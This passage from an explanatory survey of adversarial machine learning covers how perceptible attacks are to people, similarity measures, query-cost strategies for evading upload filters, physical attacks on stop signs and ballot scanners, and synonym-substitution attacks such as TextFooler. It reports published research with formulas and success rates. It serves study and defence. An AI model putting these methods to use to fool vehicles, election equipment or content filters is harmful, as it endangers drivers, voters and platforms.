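| Xu and colleagues | Two face photographs side by side | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mixed pictures, half of them altered | – | 27.4% | 42% |

Part of the difference comes from how readily viewers call a picture altered. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, they rarely did, wrongly flagging only 6.9% of the unaltered pictures at 8/255 and 2% at 16/255. Overall, they were right about 60% of the time at 8/255 and 70% at 16/255, when guessing would give 50%, so they could certainly see something. More suspicious viewers would have caught more altered pictures but also flagged more unaltered ones, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms.

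The 35% in the face study is also hard to interpret, because every pair contained an altered photograph and "the same" was therefore always wrong. A volunteer who saw no difference and said so every time would score 0%, whereas one who picked at random among the three possible answers would score 33%. Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance and conclude that nobody could tell the photographs apart. But people could also score 35% by seeing the noise in about a third of the pairs and answering "the same" for the rest, and the overall error rate isn't enough to tell which happened.

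The bird study found a higher detection rate at 8/255, even though the face study's side-by-side comparison should have made the task easier. Participants in the bird study had seen examples first and saw five versions of each photograph, so they could learn what the noise looked like and compare from memory. The bird pictures were also only 224 pixels wide, while the faces were high-resolution. If a screen enlarges a small picture, it enlarges the noise too. The studies also used different attacks, which alone can make a large difference.

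Zhao and colleagues tested this directly in a second experiment. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each of four attacks, all with a limit of 16/255. They had to pick the 20 that looked most altered, believing that the other 20 were untouched. They picked 84% of the pictures from one attack, 54% from another, and 30% and 32% from the last two. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, the percentages are only useful for comparing the attacks with each other. The attack picked most often changed each value by 0.054 on average, and the one picked least often by 0.030. But the attack with the 54% rate changed values by slightly more than either, 0.059 on average, and was much harder to spot than the one with 84%, so the pattern of the noise evidently matters as well as its average size.

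All three studies told people to look for alterations. Someone scrolling through photographs without that instruction would probably notice less. A forensic examiner with the original file could find any change by subtracting one picture from the other. Whether a perturbation is imperceptible therefore depends on the viewer and the situation, which the 8/255 limit doesn't take into account.

Visible noise spoils a photograph that its owner wants to share. Xu and colleagues found that a higher limit protected faces better, and at 16/255 the generator's imitations were almost unrecognisable. Earlier methods used limits of up to 32/255, but Xu and colleagues chose 4/255 because people can easily see the noise at the larger limits. The owner has to weigh protection against appearance, just as a spammer has to weigh getting through the filter against keeping the sales pitch.

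### Two substitutes for human eyes

Asking people about every picture is slow, so researchers often use a formula for visual similarity. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, dates from 2004. It compares two pictures x and y in small windows. For each window,

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average brightness in the two windows, σₓ² and σᵧ² measure how much the brightness varies within each window, and σₓᵧ measures how much the brightness in the two windows varies together. The constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by numbers close to zero. The overall score is the average over all windows, and identical pictures score 1.

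Unlike a norm, SSIM depends on the image to which the noise is added. If half the values in a flat grey window move up by 8/255 and half move down, the window scores 0.48, using the usual c₂ of 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. If the same noise is added to a window of leaves, where brightness already varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, the score is 0.99, provided the noise is unrelated to the leaves. This matches the common experience that grain is easy to see in a clear sky and hard to see in foliage.

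LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), released in 2018, runs both pictures through a neural network trained to recognise images and compares the network's internal values at several layers. It squares the differences, weights them, averages them over the picture and adds up the results from each layer. Its designers fitted the weights to human judgements about which of two distorted patches looked more like an original. Identical pictures score 0, and higher scores mean greater differences.

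*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) measured its perturbations with both and compared them with two everyday operations, saving the picture again as a high-quality JPEG and cropping two pixels before resizing it. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a collection of attacked pictures for testing detectors of AI-generated images, measured its perturbations at three limits.

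| Change | LPIPS (0 = identical) | SSIM (1 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Two-pixel crop and resize | 0.074 | 0.696 |
| Attack at 8/255, Khanmohammadi and colleagues | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Attack at 8/255, Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Attack at 16/255, Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Attack at 32/255, Eddoubi and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.47 |

The attack of Khanmohammadi and colleagues is about as noticeable as the crop according to LPIPS. The crop scores much worse than the attack on SSIM, because cropping shifts everything slightly and SSIM compares windows at fixed positions. The norms have the same weakness. The attack and the JPEG differ on both measures, and the JPEG's LPIPS score is about a tenth of the attack's.

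Some pictures also change much more than the average. For one combination of model and dataset, the mean LPIPS score in the study by Khanmohammadi and colleagues was 0.074, but the highest was 0.385, close to the mean Eddoubi and colleagues found at 32/255. Neither group claims that its changes are imperceptible. Khanmohammadi and colleagues call the perturbation small but concede that a minority of pictures look altered on close inspection. Eddoubi and colleagues point out that a lower score means less measured distortion, and that neither measure has a threshold below which people see no change.

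A study could still set the budget with LPIPS instead of a norm, but LPIPS relies on a neural network, and Muthukumar and colleagues note that attackers can fool such measures too. An attacker who knows the LPIPS limit can search for a picture that stays within it but is visibly distorted. LPIPS is therefore more trustworthy for checking a finished attack than for setting the attacker's limit.

### Limits that depend on the place

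The example of the sky and the leaves suggests allowing larger changes in busy parts of a picture than in flat ones. Croce and Hein did this in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), where the permitted change to a pixel depends on how much the colours around it vary. The limit varies even more across the picture when an attacker uses a sticker, because pixels inside the sticker can change almost freely and those outside it cannot change at all.

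Other limits depend on which parts of the picture matter. Redgrave and Czajka forbid all changes to the important parts, such as the bird in a photograph of a bird, and allow the full 8/255 elsewhere. PART (2024) instead reduces the limit in the unimportant parts. Both methods generate pictures for adversarial training. In Redgrave and Czajka's tests, the attacker could change any pixel, regardless of the rule used in training.

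| Network and training (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, uniform limit | 74% | 28% |
| Smaller network, important parts protected | 82% | 35% |
| Smaller network, limit reduced elsewhere (PART) | 80% | 35% |
| Larger network, uniform limit | 84% | 46% |
| Larger network, important parts protected | 86% | 37% |
| Larger network, limit reduced elsewhere (PART) | 78% | 34% |

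On the smaller network both rules beat the uniform limit, even though they protect opposite parts of the picture. On the larger one the uniform limit gave the best protection at 8/255. Developers therefore have some reason to experiment with where the noise goes during training, but they can't tell from these results which parts of a picture a real attacker would alter, because that depends on what the attacker wants to keep. A film pirate can scribble over the corner of a frame but not over the actors' faces, so a model of this attacker should limit changes to the important regions more tightly than changes elsewhere. The rule that protects the bird is closer to this, although a pirate could change the pixels in the corner by far more than 8/255.

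Muthukumar and colleagues make the limit depend on the direction of the change. For a picture x, they call a direction u unsafe if moving far enough along it would give a picture with a different correct label. The size of a perturbation δ is then

d(x, δ) = the largest value, over all unsafe directions u, of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / g(x, u)

The term ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves the picture in direction u, and g(x, u) is how far the picture can move in that direction before its label changes. Suppose there is only one unsafe direction, and the label changes after a distance of 10 along it. A perturbation of length 8 in that direction has size 0.8, while one of length 20 at right angles to it has size 0. Blur can therefore count as small and a change towards another object as large, even when their norms are equal.

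Nobody has a list of unsafe directions, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate them from training pictures with other labels. Under their measure, noise, blur and compression on ImageNet counted as small changes, while changes that altered the label were excluded. The permitted perturbations form a convex set, so existing attacks need little modification to stay inside it. But a straight line from one photograph to another passes through blends that look like double exposures, and a rose hip would rarely come to look like something else that way. The measure is meant to preserve the correct label and ignores visibility, so a heavily and obviously blurred picture can still fall within the limit.

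### Computing time and the price of a query

Even a perfect measure of how visible a change is would leave out most of what an attack requires. Khanmohammadi and colleagues kept the limit at 8/255 and varied how much access the attacker had. In their experiment, one model answers a question about a picture, and a second, independent model judges whether the answer is correct. The attacker alters the picture to mislead the second model without changing the first model's answer. The researchers scored the second model by how often it rates a correct answer above a wrong one, where a score of 0.5 is chance level.

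| Attacker's access to the second model | Score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None; the attack targets only the first model | 0.571 |
| Sees its yes-or-no verdicts | 0.601 |
| Sees its numerical scores | 0.480 |
| White-box | 0.287 |

The two attackers with the least access did about equally badly, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues don't consider the difference between them meaningful. But white-box access was enough to make the second model systematically wrong. The pixel budget was the same in every row, so it can't explain these differences. The attacker who saw only verdicts also needed more queries against the best judging model, with a median of 132 to change a verdict for the first time, compared with 52 to 63 against weaker models.

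An attacker without access to the detector can partly make up for it by accepting more visible noise. Eddoubi and colleagues built their perturbations against seven detectors of AI-generated images and then tried them on others. For OmniAID, the same kind of score fell from 0.78 on unaltered pictures to 0.29 at a limit of 8/255 and 0.09 at 32/255. For AIDE, it fell from 0.78 to 0.66 and then to 0.50. Someone spreading a fake news photograph might accept the extra grain, since real news photographs are often grainy.

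Computing time can be part of the budget as well:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and number of steps ≤ T

Eddoubi and colleagues varied both the pixel limit and the number of steps to tune their attack. They measured success as the average percentage drop in the scores of detectors the attack had not targeted. With ten steps, this drop was 64.8% at 8/255, 78.7% at 16/255 and 86.8% at 32/255. Going from ten steps to thirty tripled the computation and changed these figures by at most 4.6 points, so doubling the pixel limit from 8/255 helped this attack much more than tripling the computation. Long runs can even make an attack less effective when the attacker lacks access to the target, because the perturbation overfits the models used to build it.

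An attacker who learns by querying the target has another cost, which depends on the answers. Lowd and Meek counted every test message equally, and so do most studies of attacks on images. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr objected to this in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023). When someone uploads a banned picture and the filter accepts it, nothing happens. When the filter flags it, the platform may slow down or suspend the account. The two outcomes should therefore have different prices:

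cost = (accepted queries × price of an accepted query) + (flagged queries × price of a flagged query)

Their title refers to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall, with only a few eggs to break. Many query attacks contain a similar search. The attacker has a banned picture that the filter flags and a harmless one that it accepts, and looks for the point between them where the verdict changes. Suppose the attacker wants to locate that point to within 1/1,024 of the distance. The quickest way is to test the midpoint, keep the half that contains the change, and repeat. A more cautious attacker starts at the harmless end and moves towards the banned picture in steps of 1/32. When the filter flags a query, the attacker returns to the last accepted point and continues in steps of 1/1,024. The most cautious attacker takes the small steps from the beginning.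 If the change is equally likely to be anywhere, the average numbers of queries are roughly these:

| Search method | Accepted queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated halving | 5 | 5 |
| Large steps, then small ones | 31 | 2 |
| Small steps only | 512 | 1 |

Halving uses the fewest queries in total. If a flagged query counts as more than about nine accepted ones, the two-stage search does better than halving, and above about 480, the slowest method does best. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks to reduce flagged queries and cut them by a factor of between 1.5 and 7.3, often by making many more accepted ones. A platform that suspends accounts after a single flagged upload therefore makes an attack harder without making its classifier more accurate, and a count of total queries would not show this.

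## Road signs and ballots: changes made to physical objects

An attacker who wants a car to misread a road sign can't set each pixel exactly, as they could when editing an image file, because the car's own camera produces the image. They have to alter the sign itself, which the camera then photographs from changing distances and angles and in varying light. A pixel change of 8/255 may well disappear in these photographs, so the attacker usually needs a change that people can see.

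### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tried to make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They allowed changes only on the sign, since an attacker can't control the background. The changes had to be strong enough for a camera to pick up, use colours that a printer can reproduce, and work from many positions. Their method looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

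λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + N(δ) + average over photographs i of L(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

M is a mask that equals 1 where a sticker may go and 0 elsewhere, so the perturbation cannot extend beyond the permitted area. Within that area, the method penalises the perturbation's size but does not cap it, and the researchers choose the penalty's weight, λ. N penalises unprintable colours. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies together the differences from every printable colour, so an exact match with any of them makes the product zero. L is the loss for y*, the wrong answer that the attacker wants. The method averages L over photographs of the sign from various distances and angles and in varying light, and Tᵢ rotates and scales the sticker to fit each photograph.

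To find where to put the stickers, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the search over the whole sign with an ℓ1 penalty, which concentrates the changes where the classifier is most sensitive. They then used a mask to limit the changes to those places and ran the search again with an ℓ2 penalty.

One design was a faint pattern on a full-size poster of the sign. The others used stickers on a real sign, either as graffiti reading "LOVE" and "HATE" or as black and white blocks resembling abstract art. The stickers are plainly visible, but Eykholt and colleagues argue that people expect graffiti on road signs and ignore it. They report no test of this on drivers. The formula penalises the size of the change but has no term for how easily people ignore it, so the disguise comes from the shape of the mask.

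They measured success from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet from the sign and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame.

| Change to the stop sign | Classifier trained on | Success when stationary | Success from a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint poster | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | US signs | 67% | – |
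| Abstract stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | Mostly German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These results depend on conditions that favour the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers, had white-box access to them, and cropped each photograph to the sign by hand. When they cropped the photographs partly at random, the abstract stickers produced the intended answer 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other, and some wrong answer at least 90% of the time. A car also needs a detector to find the sign before it can classify it. A reply from the same year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), reported the finding in its title. Eykholt and colleagues later adapted the method to fool a detector.

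The stickers can cover a large area. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test of the same method with two printed bars covering about 19% of a 35 mph sign. Four ordinary networks, each shown the sign from four distances of up to 4.6 metres, read it correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and in 12 with a defence.

### Knocking the sign over

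Gilmer and colleagues object that it takes less skill to knock the sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. A car will miss a sign lying on the ground in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs on them, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing and misleading signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt the value of a classifier that resists small perturbations but classifies ordinary signs less accurately.

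The best reason for an attacker to put stickers on a stop sign rather than remove it is that a missing sign endangers everybody. Drivers report it, and a road crew replaces it. A sign with stickers still works for human drivers, so it could stay up for months, and anyone who notices the stickers will probably take them for vandalism. This matters if the attacker wants to harm only automated cars, perhaps those of a single manufacturer, but much less if the aim is just to cause a crash.

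Infrared light lets an attacker alter a sign with a pattern that people can't see. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, printed patterns on transparent film and projected them onto signs with an infrared flashlight. Cameras without an infrared filter detect these patterns, and many carmakers leave the filter out because it costs money and makes the camera worse in the dark. The equipment costs less than $50 and takes a few tens of seconds to set up, whereas earlier attacks used infrared lasers costing thousands of dollars. Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, used a near-infrared display that the attacker can switch remotely, and tested it from up to 20 metres away. Such an attacker could wait for a particular car and leave nothing on the sign afterwards.

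### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the first large test of such attacks in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from the car, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues. They made two versions of each, using different publicly available detectors as stand-ins for the cars' unknown software. They then drove four popular 2023 and 2024 car models past altered stop signs and 25 mph signs.

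Of 30 combinations of attack, stand-in model, car and sign, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in every run, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and one of them used the method of Eykholt and colleagues. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported against models the attack was not built for.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason in how the cars remember signs. They showed each car a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work along the whole approach, whereas a fake sign has to fool the car only once. If s₁ to sₘ are the success rates on successive stretches of road, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign, then

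chance of hiding a sign = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

chance of planting a fake sign = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₘ)

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success on each of five stretches of road. The attacker hides a real sign only 3% of the time, because the attack must succeed on every stretch, but plants a fake one 97% of the time, because one success is enough. The usual measure, an average over all frames, would give 50% for both. In a white-box test, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues had an average success rate of 57% over the last 30 metres, but only 10% between 5 and 10 metres from the sign. Allowing for the system's memory of earlier detections reduces the attack's success rate to 6.6%.

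That figure may understate the risk, because it counts an attack as a failure even if the car detects the stop sign too late to stop, such as from five metres away at 25 mph. Memory also can't fully explain the results on real cars. The only car without it resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the car that two attacks fooled has it.

Attacks that plant a fake sign have done much better. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to design 60 cm posters that look like street art or advertising but detectors classify as road signs. On two production cars, the posters made a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing sign appear on the display in 97% of runs. Because there is no original sign, there is no perturbation to measure, so Ma and colleagues asked 121 people about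 the pictures instead. 21% saw a real sign in them, compared with 90% for a genuine one. But 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, so the posters may well attract attention.

A version of the knocked-over-sign objection applies here, because an attacker could put up a copy of a real 5 km/h sign instead. Ma and colleagues answer that a poster looks like ordinary street clutter and, unlike a counterfeit sign, doesn't break traffic regulations.

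A wrong symbol on the dashboard doesn't necessarily lead to an accident. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in simulation, where their fake stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks that caused over 70% of detections to fail had no effect on the complete driving system, which also tracks objects and plans its route.

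### Faint marks on ballots

On most US paper ballots, voters fill in a bubble beside a candidate's name, and a scanner detects which bubbles are filled. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studies what could happen if machine-learning models classified the bubbles instead. In the paper's scenario, an attacker breaks into the company that prints the ballots and adds faint noise to a candidate's empty bubble so that the scanner counts it as a vote. White-box access is realistic here because the latest federal guidelines require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify marks.

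Voters handle these ballots and expect the bubbles to be empty, so the attacker has good reason to make the change nearly invisible. To find out how strong the change could be, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, showed six US election-security experts printed examples. For each of four models and six kinds of attack, the experts chose the strength they considered unnoticeable. The researchers then used the most common answer for all four models. Each bubble image has 2,000 pixels.

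| Limit on the change | Strengths tested | Experts' choices | Strength used |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 to 255/255 | 4/255 to 32/255 | 16/255 |
| ℓ1 | 2 to 2,000 | 2 to 20 | 20 |
| ℓ2 | 1 to 45 | 1 to 5 | 2 |
| ℓ0 | 1 to 2,000 pixels | 1 to 10 pixels | 1 pixel |
| 20 pixels, with a cap on each | 4/255 to 255/255 | 32/255 to 255/255 | 64/255 |
| ℓ0, with larger changes allowed in busy areas | 1 to 2,000 pixels | 1 to 200 pixels | 1 pixel |

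Asking experts to look at printed paper is much better than borrowing 8/255 from photographs. But Kamal and colleagues used the same strengths against all four models, although noise built for one model can be easier to see than noise built for another. They attacked CaiT, the largest model, at 16/255 under ℓ∞ and 20 under ℓ1, though no expert chose more than 8/255 or 4 for it. Across all four models, 13 of the 24 choices for ℓ1 were below 20.

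They tested each attack on 1,000 bubbles, half blank and half filled, which they printed on an office laser printer, scanned, and cleaned up with a denoising network. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after printing.

| Model | ℓ∞ at 16/255 | ℓ1 at 20 | ℓ2 at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 50% → 58% | 50% → 60% | 50% → 55% |
| VGG-16 | 0% → 100% | 50% → 71% | 0% → 95% |
| ResNet-20 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 97% | 0% → 99% |
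| CaiT | 50% → 54% | 50% → 50% | 50% → 50% |

Before printing, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks made two of the models wrong about every bubble. Printing almost cancelled both attacks on those models, and ℓ1 became the most effective attack on three of the four models. The single-pixel attack had no effect after printing. An accuracy of 50% often means that the model reads every bubble as a vote, whether blank or filled, which is what this attacker wants.

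CaiT's accuracy after printing depends heavily on the strength. At 8/255, the highest ℓ∞ strength that any expert chose for this model, it was 97%, not 54%. Under ℓ1, it was 75% at a strength of 4. The ℓ2 result is better supported, since four of the six experts chose a strength of 2 or more for this model.

### From misread bubbles to an election result

The attacker also has to decide how many ballots to alter. In the model of Kamal and colleagues, candidate B leads candidate A by Δ, as a share of all ballots, and the attacker adds a mark for A to a share c of them. Voters for A fill in the bubble anyway. If a voter skips the race, the machine counts a vote for A. If a voter chooses B, the machine sees two votes, and Kamal and colleagues assume that officials discard both. With p_B as B's share of all ballots, the expected lead becomes

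Δ − c × (1 + Δ − p_B)

Suppose 10,000 people vote, with 46% choosing B, 44% choosing A and 10% skipping the race. B leads by 200 votes, and altering 357 random ballots makes the race about even. Chance affects both how people vote and who receives the altered ballots, so the full formula gives about 632 altered ballots for a 95% chance of success. With a million voters and the same shares, the figure is about 38,500, a smaller proportion because chance matters less.

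This assumes that the machine misreads every altered ballot. If it misreads only half of them, the attacker must alter twice as many. ResNet-20 misread just 29 of the 1,000 printed bubbles under the ℓ1 attack. If all 29 were blank, the success rate on blank bubbles was 5.8%, and altering all 10,000 ballots would still give the attacker about a 91% chance. Mahmood and colleagues also note that a 5% success rate would be a failure in most research on adversarial examples but can be enough to change the result of a close race.

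The attacker can therefore make less visible changes to more ballots. Against CaiT, lowering the ℓ1 strength from 20 to 4 roughly doubles the number of ballots needed, from about 630 to about 1,240, if the errors all fall on blank bubbles. Whether this helps the attacker depends on how likely people are to notice the changes, which a norm on each bubble doesn't measure.

### Getting caught, and trying again

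If one voter in a thousand would notice an altered ballot and report it, the chance of at least one report is 47% with 632 altered ballots and 71% with 1,240. The fainter marks are safer only if they reduce each voter's chance of noticing by more than half. Neither the ballot formula nor the stop-sign formula includes the risk of being caught. The ballots also leave evidence, since about 290 of the 632 would appear to have two votes in the same race, although a person looking at the paper would see only one. Mahmood and colleagues note that audits of paper ballots can reveal a wrong result, though finding the cause may be difficult or impossible.

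Both formulas also omit materials and labour. Paper and stickers are cheap, but breaking into a ballot printer might not be, and none of these studies includes an estimate of that cost. Computing the noise is a smaller problem, since every blank bubble is supposed to be identical and the attacker can reuse one pattern. The $50 that Zimmer and colleagues give for their infrared attack covers only the equipment. Their attacker also needs access to the target classifier, perhaps through a car's debug interface, to test patterns and see its scores.

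Failed attempts would add to the attacker's costs. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, each combination either worked every time or never did, so putting a failed sticker back up would be pointless. An attacker would have to try different designs on the target model of car, which means buying, borrowing or renting one. Someone altering ballots has less chance to correct mistakes, because no one can change the ballots once they reach the polling places.

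## Film reviews: replacing words without changing the meaning

An attacker can make a pixel 3% brighter, but the smallest change to a sentence adds, removes or replaces a whole character. Changing one letter turns "the film is not good" into "the film is now good", while replacing "film" with "movie" takes five such changes and keeps the meaning. Because the number of changed characters doesn't reliably show whether a sentence still means the same thing, researchers combine several limits instead.

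Much of this research uses film reviews, which a classifier labels as positive or negative. Large labelled collections exist, and anyone who can read a review can check the classifier's answer.

### Five limits on rewording

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes four kinds of limit, on spelling, meaning, grammar and how suspicious the text looks. Many studies also limit the share of words changed. The table shows how an attacker could break each limit by altering Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" All the examples except "May I liken you" come from the paper.

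| Limit | What it is meant to ensure | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (characters added, removed or replaced) | Readers can still recognise the words | Shall i conpp$haaare thee to a 5umm3r's day? |
| Share of words changed | Most of the original remains | May I liken you to a summer's day? |
| Similarity of meaning | The correct label stays the same | Shall I compare thee to a winter's day? |
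| Grammar | The writing looks competent | Shall I compares thee to a summer's day? |
| Non-suspicion | Nobody suspects an alteration | Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day? |

The limits on what an attacker can change depend on the attacker's goal. A student who wants to get a plagiarised paper past a checker has to keep the grammar correct. Someone who distributes a pirated PDF, like the film pirates on YouTube, can make visible changes as long as the content survives. Replacing a word without changing the meaning can still change the correct label, for example if a classifier has to tell modern from early modern English and "why" is changed to "wherefore".

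To measure similarity of meaning, researchers usually run both texts through a model that turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions match. For two vectors u and v of length 1, as Morris and colleagues show,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

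A minimum cosine of 0.9 is thus the same as a maximum ℓ2 distance of 0.45. Text attacks therefore have a distance constraint too, but it applies to numbers that a model computes from the words, and that model can be wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes attacks on these constraints, which look for sentences that pass the similarity check although their meaning has changed. LPIPS can be wrong about photographs in the same way.

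### TextFooler on one review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. The attacker has black-box access and sees the classifier's confidence in each answer. One of the attacked reviews reads: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." In the walk-through below, the replacements are real but the confidence figures are invented.

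TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and measures how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. If the classifier is 95% confident that the full review is negative, but only 60% confident without "contrived", that word gets an importance score of 0.35. If deleting a word flips the answer, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the wrong label. It then sorts the words by importance and skips common ones such as "the" and "none".

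TextFooler then collects up to 50 replacements for "contrived" whose vectors have a cosine of at least 0.7 with the vector for "contrived", though Morris and colleagues give this cut-off as 0.5. It keeps only words with the same part of speech, tries each one in the sentence, and rejects any that bring the sentence's similarity score below a threshold. It sends the remaining versions of the sentence to the classifier. If any of them changes the classifier's answer, TextFooler picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

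Replacing "contrived" with "engineered" might lower the classifier's confidence that the review is negative to 75%. Replacing "totally" with "fully" might then lower it to 60%, and replacing "situations" with "circumstances" might lower it to 45%, so the classifier labels the review positive. The new sentence is a bit stiff but still clearly negative.

Jin and colleagues write that they compare each new sentence with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the version before the latest replacement. Under the pseudocode's rule, several small shifts in meaning could add up to a large one without breaking the limit.

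TextFooler reduced the accuracy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, from 86% to 11.5% on single-sentence film reviews. It changed 16.7% of the words, or about three per review, and queried the model 166 times on average. On full-length reviews, which average 215 words, it changed only 6.1% of the words, or about 13 per review. The same limit on the share of words changed therefore allows many more replacements in a long text. Removing the limit on sentence similarity would have lowered BERT's accuracy on the short reviews only from 11.5% to 6.2%, so that limit barely hindered the attack.

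Jin and colleagues also asked people about 100 reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an older kind of network than BERT. Two native English speakers completed each task. Their labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. They rated the grammar of the altered reviews 4.01 out of 5, compared with 4.22 for the originals. They also judged whether the two versions were similar (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the average score was 0.91. By these measures, TextFooler largely preserved the reviews' meaning and grammar.

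### Asking whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues objected to the question about similarity because people tend to call two sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed. They instead showed people the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They used 100 successful attacks from each of three collections of reviews and got ten answers per attack.

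TextFooler's average rating was 3.28, and an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. Both were below 4, "agree", which Morris and colleagues had set as the minimum for an attack that preserves meaning. In one of TextFooler's successes, a film that was "hardly memorable" became "just memorable". In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and BERT changed its answer to negative. This counts as an error, but many readers would also have judged the altered review negative.

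TextFooler often broke its other limits too. A grammar checker found more errors in half of its outputs than in the original text. One of these outputs changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". When people read single-sentence reviews in random order, they identified 57% of the altered ones and wrongly flagged 18.6% of the originals. Their overall accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

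Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to set the thresholds. They asked people whether swapping one word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between words. For sent  similarity, they generated attacks at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where people agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. They also added the grammar checker but did not change the search for replacements.

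| | Full-length film reviews | Business reviews (Yelp) | Single-sentence film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved, original limits | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved, stricter limits | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, original limits | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, stricter limits | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

Removing the word threshold raised the attack's success rate on the single-sentence reviews the most, from 10.6% to 52.9%. Removing the sentence threshold raised it to 28.7%, and removing the grammar checker raised it to 11.6%.

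A success rate of 10.6% probably understates what a careful attacker could do. Morris and colleagues chose thresholds that gave good ratings on average, but these also reject some harmless replacements. A person choosing words by hand could use a synonym that fits the sentence well but scores only 0.85. The original 86.6% is too high, though, because it includes many reviews whose meaning changed.

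Loose limits can also make one attack look better than another. Jin and colleagues reported higher success rates for TextFooler than for GeneticAttack, but that lead came from TextFooler's looser limits. Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same limits using *TextAttack* (2020), a software library that separates an attack's limits from its search method. GeneticAttack's search did better, by about four percentage points with TextFooler's limits and 1.4 points with the stricter ones, although it needed at least 40 times as many queries.

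The limits also matter for adversarial training, because each altered review keeps the label of its original. Training BERT on TextFooler's outputs made it less accurate on ordinary reviews, while training on the stricter attack's outputs made it slightly more accurate. Neither made it significantly harder to attack. Jin and colleagues had found that adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues suspect that this gain came from chance differences between training runs, which were large in their own tests.

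### Nine attacks and 378 readers

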